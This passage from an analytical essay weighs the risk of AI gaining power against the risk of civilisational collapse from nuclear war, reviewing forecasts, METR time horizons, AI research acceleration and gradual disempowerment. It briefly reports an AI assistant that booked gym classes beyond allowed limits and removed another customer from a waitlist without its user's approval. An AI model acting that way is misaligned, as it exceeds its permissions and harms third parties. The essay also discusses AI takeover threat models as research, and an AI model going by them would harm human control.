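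Some of the tournament's participants also estimated the chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030. The superforecasters' median was 4%, eight times their figure for the death of a tenth of humanity, so they expected roughly one such attack in eight to end in a disaster on that scale. The only available estimates of this fraction are judgements like theirs.

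The tournament's timing probably lowered the estimates for AI and raised those for nuclear war. Forecasters made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and while many people feared that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine.

The superforecasters were calm about AI largely because they doubted that very advanced AI would arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume AGI by 2070, defining it more strictly than usual, as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transforms the world to a similar degree. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that under this assumption the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction caused by AI without the assumption. The AI experts' medians were 6% and 2%. The superforecasters' separate estimates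 for nuclear war, pandemics and natural disasters add up to less than 0.1%, so AI must account for most of the increase in their median.

Nobody asked the forecasters how assuming AGI would change their estimates of the chance that a tenth of humanity dies. If it multiplied the superforecasters' 2.13% for AI by the same factor, the result would be about 9%, more than double their 4% for nuclear weapons, and even the more sceptical group would consider AI the greater danger.

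Hadshar compares the tournament with the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which puts much more weight on AI. Ord gives a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within about a century, and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. These are one person's judgements, and Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A permanent AI takeover could therefore qualify even if it left everyone alive, while a nuclear war that ended industrial civilisation for two centuries would not, provided that humanity eventually recovered. For this reason, Ord's ratio of a hundred to one does not give the odds that AI takes power before war causes collapse.

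### Newer estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents newer forecasts, from May and June 2026. The institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely it was that more than a tenth of humanity would die, depending on how fast AI progresses until 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave an AI catastrophe on this scale a 1% chance by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and 5% and 10% if it is rapid.

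The institute also asked about a catastrophe of that size from any cause. For a world of rapid AI progress, the median expert estimated a 15% chance by 2100. The median share of that risk attributed to AI was about two-thirds, more than nuclear war, pandemics and all other causes combined. For a world of slow progress, the share was about 30%. How the risk from AI compares with that from nuclear war therefore depends heavily on how fast AI advances over the next few years.

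The 2026 experts were no more pessimistic than the AI specialists of 2022, who gave a 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100 without assuming rapid progress. The groups contain different people, so this is weak evidence about whether anyone changed their mind, but it suggests that four years of quick progress had not persuaded AI experts in general that catastrophe was more likely.

Some estimates are much higher, usually because they are for much smaller events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 AI experts in late 2025, found that they gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years if nothing special was done. But the study's examples of a catastrophic outcome include a loss of more than $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause. On the institute's 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the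 median superforecaster a 70% chance, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050.

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts and update them over time. In November 2025, its users gave a 25% chance that someone would detonate a nuclear weapon as an act of war by 2050, in response to tetraspace's (2020) question *Will a nuclear weapon be detonated as an act of war*. That is about 1.2% a year, the same as Laplace's rule gives, possibly because many users start from the same historical record.

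Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) covers disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity. In mid-2025, users gave a 22% chance that nuclear war would be the cause if such a disaster occurred. Their figure for AI was 37% in an older reading and 30% in another reading. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), they also gave an AI catastrophe a 45% chance of killing at least 95% of people, against 5% for a nuclear one. The tournament's medians also imply that an AI catastrophe, if it happened, would be far more likely than a nuclear one to leave almost nobody alive.

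Metaculus forecasts are also inconsistent. On *How many nuclear weapons will be detonated offensively by 2050?* (2021), users gave about a 52% chance that at least one would be, roughly twice the 25% on the yes-or-no question. A possible explanation, from a comment under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, is that different people answer each question.

### How far to trust the forecasts

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. Across four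 measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

These errors are a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimates of AI risk, because those estimates depended heavily on AI progressing slowly. They give less reason to adopt the experts' 12%, because a forecaster can be right about AI's progress in mathematics and still be wrong about whether AI will kill people. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than they would have by predicting that nothing would change. For rare disasters, that prediction is hard to beat because it is correct every year until the disaster happens.

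The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their long-term forecasts, so that accuracy doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to believe. This weakens an earlier argument for trusting the less worried participants. The tournament had rewarded people for predicting one another's answers, because nobody can yet check forecasts for 2100, and those who did this best tended to give lower risks. Among the AI experts in the top fifth, the median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 3%, compared with 12% for all the AI experts, but there were only five people in that top group.

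*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that discussion over four months did little to close the gap between experts and superforecasters, despite incentives for both sides to share their best arguments. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a follow-up with 22 people who started even further apart. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Selection may explain part of the gap, because people who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying it. But superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions that were resolved within months, so their skill may not carry over to forecasting a new technology over decades.

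In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. The researchers had picked subjects that change slowly and have precedents, to give forecasters a fair chance. They acknowledge that their samples were small and their schedule was rushed. The specialists' advantage disappeared when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had occurred before 2022, so it may partly reflect how history happened to turn out.

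Tetlock and colleagues also describe mistakes people make when combining yearly risks. A constant risk of 1% a year comes to about 63% over a century, but averaging the yearly figures gives 1% and adding them gives 100%. Many of the disagreements about risk by 2100 could partly reflect errors of this kind, as well as real differences of opinion about the world.

Forecasts of nuclear war are almost impossible to score. In 1997, 11 nuclear experts gave a median 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 50 years. If the median was right and the danger was constant, the chance of no such attack by now was still about 82%.

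Even skilled forecasters can disagree widely about nuclear risk because there have been so few past crises to learn from. The Carnegie Endowment gives an example from March 2022, when eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the next month. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest. The Carnegie researchers do not blame forecasting as a method, since in their own workshops it exposed deep disagreements about how wars escalate. A precise-looking median, such as 5% or 1%, can hide quite different theories of nuclear war among the forecasters.

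The surveys also seem inconsistent with each other. In 2022, superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 1.83% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. In 2024, superforecasters gave them only a 1% chance of killing 10 million people by 2045. The smaller disaster should be at least as likely, and the longer period covered by the 2022 forecast is not enough to explain the difference, since the annual rates are about 0.06% for the larger disaster and 0.05% for the smaller. The two groups were not identical, and fear of Russian nuclear use had eased by 2024. Still, the forecasters probably were not paying close attention to the thresholds. It seems safest to treat all these numbers as uncertain by a factor of at least three, and the AI numbers by more.

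### The size of a risk and the order of events

None of these studies included a question about which danger would come first. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close, with a single survey of 447 strategists and foresight specialists in late 2025 that covered both AI and war. Of these, 58% expected AGI by 2036, defined as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across any task. More than 40% expected a world war in the same decade, and 22% expected a state or terrorist group to use a nuclear weapon. These percentages are shares of respondents and do not translate into probabilities. If every respondent thought nuclear use had a 30% chance, none would expect it, and the result would be 0%.

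A few questions connect nuclear war and AI. will_aldred (2024) asked Metaculus users whether nuclear deterrence would no longer hold five years after AGI, and in late 2025 they put the chance at 30%. This forecast helps estimate how AI might change the danger of war, but not whether AI would gain power before civilisation collapses.

The missing question of which disaster would come first matters little when both are rare. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2050, nuclear weapons have a 3.4% chance, and the two are independent. The chance of both happening is then only 0.17%, so the chance that the AI disaster comes first is almost the same as the chance that it happens at all. Order matters more when one of the events is likely, as AI control of major resources may be.

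A more serious problem is that the surveys measure deaths, not whether AI gains power or civilisation collapses. An AI system could therefore take permanent control of governments and industry without being counted as an AI catastrophe, as long as it killed few people. Both this omission and the treatment of nuclear catastrophe as collapse make war look more likely to come first than it is.

The tournament's nuclear threshold is a better guide to collapse, since a war that killed 800 million people would probably wreck industry and trade well beyond the countries that fought it. The median forecasts for such a war by 2050 correspond to a probability of about 0.06% a year among superforecasters and 0.12% among nuclear experts. The surveys contain no equivalent figure for AI gaining power over the world. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*,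 from another 2026 round with the same panel, covers when AGI will arrive and how it will affect society, but not when AI might gain that power.

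## How fast AI capabilities are advancing

AI systems would have to become considerably more capable before they could gain power over the world, so whether they could do so before war causes civilisation to collapse depends partly on how fast they improve. Researchers estimate this by extending measured trends, modelling how AI speeds up its own development, or surveying experts. As of late 2026, the trends and models mostly suggest that AI will be able to automate AI research sometime between 2027 and 2030. The best-known survey of researchers, from 2023, gives a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. The survey is older and its milestone is harder to reach, but these differences do not explain the whole gap.

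### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

The most widely used trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software and research-engineering tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the time a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80% horizon is always shorter, because models fail more often at longer tasks. A 50% horizon of five hours means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert five hours, not that the model runs for five hours.

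The newsletter Understanding AI lists these 50% horizons:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision with more tasks, estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main figures from the news site The Information: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every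 3.6 months.

A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times a 40-hour week, or 5.6 doublings. If the trend continues at 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach a working year in about 20 months, in the summer of 2028. At the slower rate of 196 days per doubling, it would take three years, until late 2029. The fastest and slowest plausible doubling times therefore give dates only about 16 months apart, and the choice between them matters less than whether the horizon measures what people take it to measure.

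One weakness is that METR has few long tasks. The January set had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the other 26. By February the best models could do almost everything in the set, which made them hard to tell apart. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update includes much longer tasks, partly to deal with this problem.

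Errors in the human times affect the trend less than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for failed human attempts and guessed times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would shift the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope, so with a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would move a forecast by about four months. The slope would be wrong if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

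Some doublings are also easier than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used the same 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between two and thirty minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in 2023 and 2024 came from this easier range. Above thirty minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, as METR had assumed, so Fithian's result gives no particular reason to expect a slowdown from here.

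The more serious doubt is whether these time horizons apply to other kinds of work. Developers improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the answer. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, horizons on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check are about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while horizons on randomly chosen work inside AI companies are a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks.

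Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap. He compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the difference from Redwood's estimate may come from the higher success rate, and Naam infers the METR horizons from models' general capability scores. If he is right, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, so horizons on messy work are about a year and a half behind METR's, provided they grow as fast. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. This matters more than the gap, because if the slower growth lasts, forecasts based on METR's chart are much too early. Four months of data from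 one company cannot settle whether it will.

METR's own update supports some of this caution. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did badly on the update's tasks that call for judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI ability, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

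### Acceleration at Anthropic

Even a steady exponential trend implies rapid change, but progress would be faster still if AI systems did much of the work of improving AI. In April 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. It fitted straight lines and accelerating curves to each measure and tested how well they predicted data held back from the fit. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The acceleration therefore does not necessarily mean that AI is speeding up research.

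A small METR team then spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, examining internal data at Anthropic, a leading AI company, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its historical rate.

The published case that Anthropic is improving its models faster than before rests on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were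 nearer 1.3 or 3.

The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that different choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise the old rate of progress. Unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

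Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models. It seems reasonable to believe that progress at Anthropic has sped up, and to treat the factor of two as a central guess.

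METR is more tentative about attributing the acceleration to AI. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

To double overall progress, AI would have to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities improve because developers train models with more computation and find better algorithms. Suppose each contributes half of normal progress. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Cotra allows for a factor of two to three.

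Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple economic model that Cotra uses, research output is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experimental computing power. With computing power fixed, tripling output takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve.

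That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tenfold figure depends on the square-root assumption and staff reports of their own productivity are a poor measure. Experiments give smaller numbers, though they measure different things. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared the two models only with each other, so it does not show how much either helps compared with no AI. It also covered only one task, which had a clear measure of success.

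One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is a doubling of progress caused by AI. Cotra believes the company has crossed this threshold, but Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

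*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating to superintelligence. More AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of research without computing power running short, which counts against the view that experiments are a severe bottleneck. Experiments could still become one when AI labour is far more plentiful. Some algorithms may also show their benefits only in very large training runs, which extra labour would not make cheaper.

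### How the AI Futures Project calculates its dates

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group has since built a mathematical model and now revises its forecasts every few months. It uses three main milestones:

- An automated coder exists when the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
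- A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a stricter standard than AGI.

The model's central quantity is effective compute, the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Effective compute grows as companies buy chips and as researchers find better methods. The calculation then runs as follows:

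1. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would need.
2. As effective compute approaches that level, AI does more of the coding, researchers run experiments sooner, and algorithms improve faster.
3. Higher effective compute also improves the AI's research taste, its skill at choosing which experiments are worth running.
4. When AI is good enough at both coding and research taste, the simulation reaches the superhuman AI researcher. From there progress depends on how far AI labour can make up for limited computing power, and on the time it takes to train new models with the improved methods.

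The result depends mostly on the first step, because nobody has observed an automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the group's three ways of anchoring the estimate. The group originally extrapolated METR's time horizon until it reached a length that seemed sufficient for automated coding, but it is unclear what length that would be, or whether any finite length would do. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's most bullish forecaster, cut his requirement from an 80% horizon of three years to one of one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

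Another anchor is the revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecaster guesses how much a company would earn when it first had an automated coder, and the model converts that revenue into a level of capability. Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on prices, competition and the supply of chips as well as on capability.

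The group prefers to anchor on coding speed-up, or uplift. An uplift of 2 means that AI makes software engineers twice as fast, and an uplift of 1 means that it makes no difference. The simple version assumes that the part above 1 grows exponentially. If *U* is today's uplift, *A* is the uplift at which an automated coder exists, and *d* is the doubling time, then:

time to automated coder = *d* × log₂((*A* − 1)/(*U* − 1))

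In August 2026, Kokotajlo's central values were *U* = 2, *A* = 20 and *d* = 5 months. The part of *U* above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. On these values, an automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

The five-month doubling time comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose estimates of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain above 1 therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because one model had been ahead of the company's trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of respect for more cautious colleagues. The starting value is just as uncertain. An experiment by METR found that AI made software developers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR believed this was too low, because people who relied on AI were less willing to join a study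 that might require them to work without it.

Putting different values into the formula, always starting from August 2026 and with an automated coder at an uplift of 20, gives these dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 12 months | November 2030 |
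| 1.04 | 12 months | mid-2035 |

Even a sceptical starting value delays the date by only a year or two if the doubling time is right. The doubling time matters more, and it is based on what employees at one company say about their own productivity. If they have been exaggerating by a constant amount, the estimated growth rate is still fairly accurate, but if they have become more enthusiastic over time, part of the measured growth is not real.

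### Revisions from April 2025 to November 2026

The group has changed its dates in both directions. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the scenario had AI surpassing human coders in early 2027, but the model behind it gave December 2028, and Eli Lifland's own median was 2030. Those dates were for a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder. By the end of 2025 Lifland's median for the automated coder was early 2032, and Kokotajlo's was late 2029. Since then their medians have moved earlier at every update:

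| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the spring revision to a faster trend on METR's new task set, newly tested models that stayed on that trend, and Kokotajlo's decision to lower his requirement for an automated coder. In August the group added the uplift and revenue anchors. Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave him nearly the same date, but they are not fully independent because he chose the uncertain inputs for each.

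There is a great deal of uncertainty around the medians. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029, and he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after January 2050. Kokotajlo was much more confident, giving a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030.

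The largest change came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all the group's forecasters now expected the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. In August even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November the forecasters also put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

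Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, measured on a logarithmic scale, the factor is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) In *AI 2027*, progress does not reach that speed until five months later. In even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4%.

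The forecasters updated their dates by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The date was later when the simulations also had to match a lower estimate for May 2026. Simpler extrapolations also gave later dates: July or September 2027 from the growth of research taste, late 2027 from the share of research tasks that Anthropic says AI performs, and mid-2028 from employees' reports of their own speed-up.

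These dates should be treated cautiously. The measurement landed in the top 4% of the model's predictions, so the model may be wrong, but the measurement may be wrong too, and METR itself would accept a total acceleration as low as 1.3. Discarding the futures that do not match the measurement leaves only the most extreme part of a model that predicted the measurement poorly. The different methods also provide little independent confirmation, because several depend on data from Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues warn that they wrote the update quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

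Some people who share the group's general outlook do not fully accept its forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. Assuming no effort to slow AI development, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Evidence for later dates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a large survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, is the main evidence of what AI researchers as a profession expect. Its median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The journal version appeared in October 2025, but the survey took place in 2023. Reasoning models did not yet exist then, and the best AI systems had time horizons of a few minutes, so the survey is a poor guide to what researchers believe now.

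Sarma and colleagues show that the survey also has internal problems. A similar survey a year earlier had given a date 13 years later, so respondents' opinion was already moving quickly. The respondents also put the full automation of labour at 2116, nearly seventy years after they expected machines to beat people at every task. Sarma and colleagues take this second milestone to include economic deployment as well as capability, but a seventy-year delay is hard to justify on those grounds. Different wordings of the same question moved the answers by ten to fifteen years. Still, people who know the field have repeatedly seen impressive laboratory results take a long time to become useful, and that experience deserves some weight.

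Tests of AI on parts of AI research are better evidence against very early dates. One such part is designing evaluations, and Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A system that cannot design useful evaluations could not yet replace a team of researchers.

There is also a gap in routine professional work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

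These failures are compatible with METR's finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic, because human researchers there can supply the ideas and reject bad results while AI does most of the implementation. The failures are harder to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up of research labour. If researchers finish a project ten times as fast, the parts they still do themselves can take at most a tenth of the time the whole project used to take. Either supplying ideas and rejecting bad results was always a small share of the work, or AI helps with these tasks more than the tests suggest, or the tenfold figure is too high.

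A superhuman AI researcher would have to exercise that judgement itself. To build one in 2027, developers would need to close a large gap in little more than a year on the kind of work where success is hardest to check and reinforcement learning helps least.

Sarma and colleagues reviewed surveys, prediction markets, trend extrapolations and models based on computing power to see why their forecasts differ. Different definitions of AGI explain only part of the disagreement, since people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. They disagree about whether present methods will keep working as developers scale them up, how quickly the economy will absorb new systems, and whether progress will accelerate when AI does the research.

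Very few long-range forecasts of AGI have reached their target dates, so there is little basis for choosing which forecasting method to trust. Sarma and colleagues found that estimates from all the main methods had moved earlier, which is some evidence that AGI is closer than forecasters used to think. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because forecasters read one another's work and respond to the same new models.

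On balance, the measurements justify much earlier dates than 2047 for AI that can do most AI research. The case for 2027 is weaker because it requires METR's estimate to be about right, the acceleration to continue, and AI's research judgement to improve as fast as its coding has. A date around 2030 requires only that present trends continue at roughly their recent pace.

### The assumption of no interruption

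All the AI Futures Project's current dates are conditional. Since August 2026 the group has forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible, and the November update assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Before August, the group's published material implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical delays, but some of the forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. A small part of the shift in their dates may therefore come from a change in what they were forecasting.

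A deliberate slowdown is a real possibility. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September 2026, and the AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Anyone who thinks a slowdown has a substantial chance of happening should expect later dates than the group publishes.

The forecasts also leave out war, which could cut off the supply of advanced chips. This omission matters more the later AI would otherwise arrive. Suppose each year brings a 1% chance of a war severe enough to halt AI development. The chance of such a war before the end of 2027 would be about 1%, so ignoring it would make almost no difference to a forecast for that year. By 2047, the chance would be about 19%. The researchers who gave the 2047 date in 2023 may have allowed for interruptions, but the question, as Sarma and colleagues describe it, didn't require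 them to.

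## From capability to power

The longer AI takes to turn capability into real influence, the more likely war is to come first. The nuclear specialists' forecasts imply a 0.12% chance per year of a war that kills a tenth of humanity. At that rate, a two-year delay adds a chance of about 0.2% that such a war comes first, and a thirty-year delay adds about 3.5%.

People who argue about AI timelines often confuse different dates. Mowshowitz distinguishes several, including the development of a capability, the first effects on the physical world, the point of no return (after which human decisions no longer change the outcome) and a visible takeover. These dates could be years apart and need not come in the expected order. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the point of no return comes before AI has built any factories.

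### Power that institutions hand over

A government or company can give power to an AI that is neither hostile nor superintelligent. The AI has to be useful enough, someone has to grant it the necessary permissions, and competition usually has to put those who refuse at a disadvantage. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, who helped create that scenario, expects an AI company to go first. Its managers would start using AI for strategic decisions and might hand nearly all of them over to it within months, because its decisions would be so much better than theirs. Governments would probably follow later, as senior officials saw colleagues achieve much more with AI.

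AI use has spread fast. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about 50% more than ChatGPT had a year earlier. But most of this use is probably advice, or help with work that a person then checks, so the number of users is a poor measure of how much power AI holds. There is no comparable count of the decisions that institutions have delegated to AI.

Delegation can go wrong even in trivial matters. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not reverse the removal. Gym staff can presumably fix such a mistake in minutes, but a ministry that had delegated benefit payments to an AI would find mistakes much harder to fix.

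Law, professional norms, organisational inertia and political opposition all slow delegation to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. Electricity is the stronger precedent for a long delay. In 1920, nearly forty years after Edison opened his first power station in New York, American factories still got only about half their mechanical power from electricity, partly because owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit from electric motors. AI needs less new equipment because offices can use it on computers they already have, and it can help with its own installation. But institutions still have to agree on who is legally responsible when AI makes a mistake, and that may take years.

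### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI system ever tried to seize it. Economies, cultures and states broadly serve human needs today, partly because people deliberately keep them that way by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The more important reason, according to the paper, is that none of these systems can function without human work and thought. People rarely notice how much influence this gives them because they have never been without it.

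In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People therefore do most of the work of production and buy most of what is produced, which they can afford because they earn wages. If AI replaces workers, that income goes to whoever owns the AI, and businesses have less reason to produce what everyone else needs.

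Several pressures push firms to hand work and decisions over to AI. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision may lose business to one that does not. Training a human expert takes years, whereas copying an AI system takes only computing power. Minimum wages and payroll taxes apply only to human workers. And once people expect machines to take over a profession, fewer train for it, which makes the change harder to undo.

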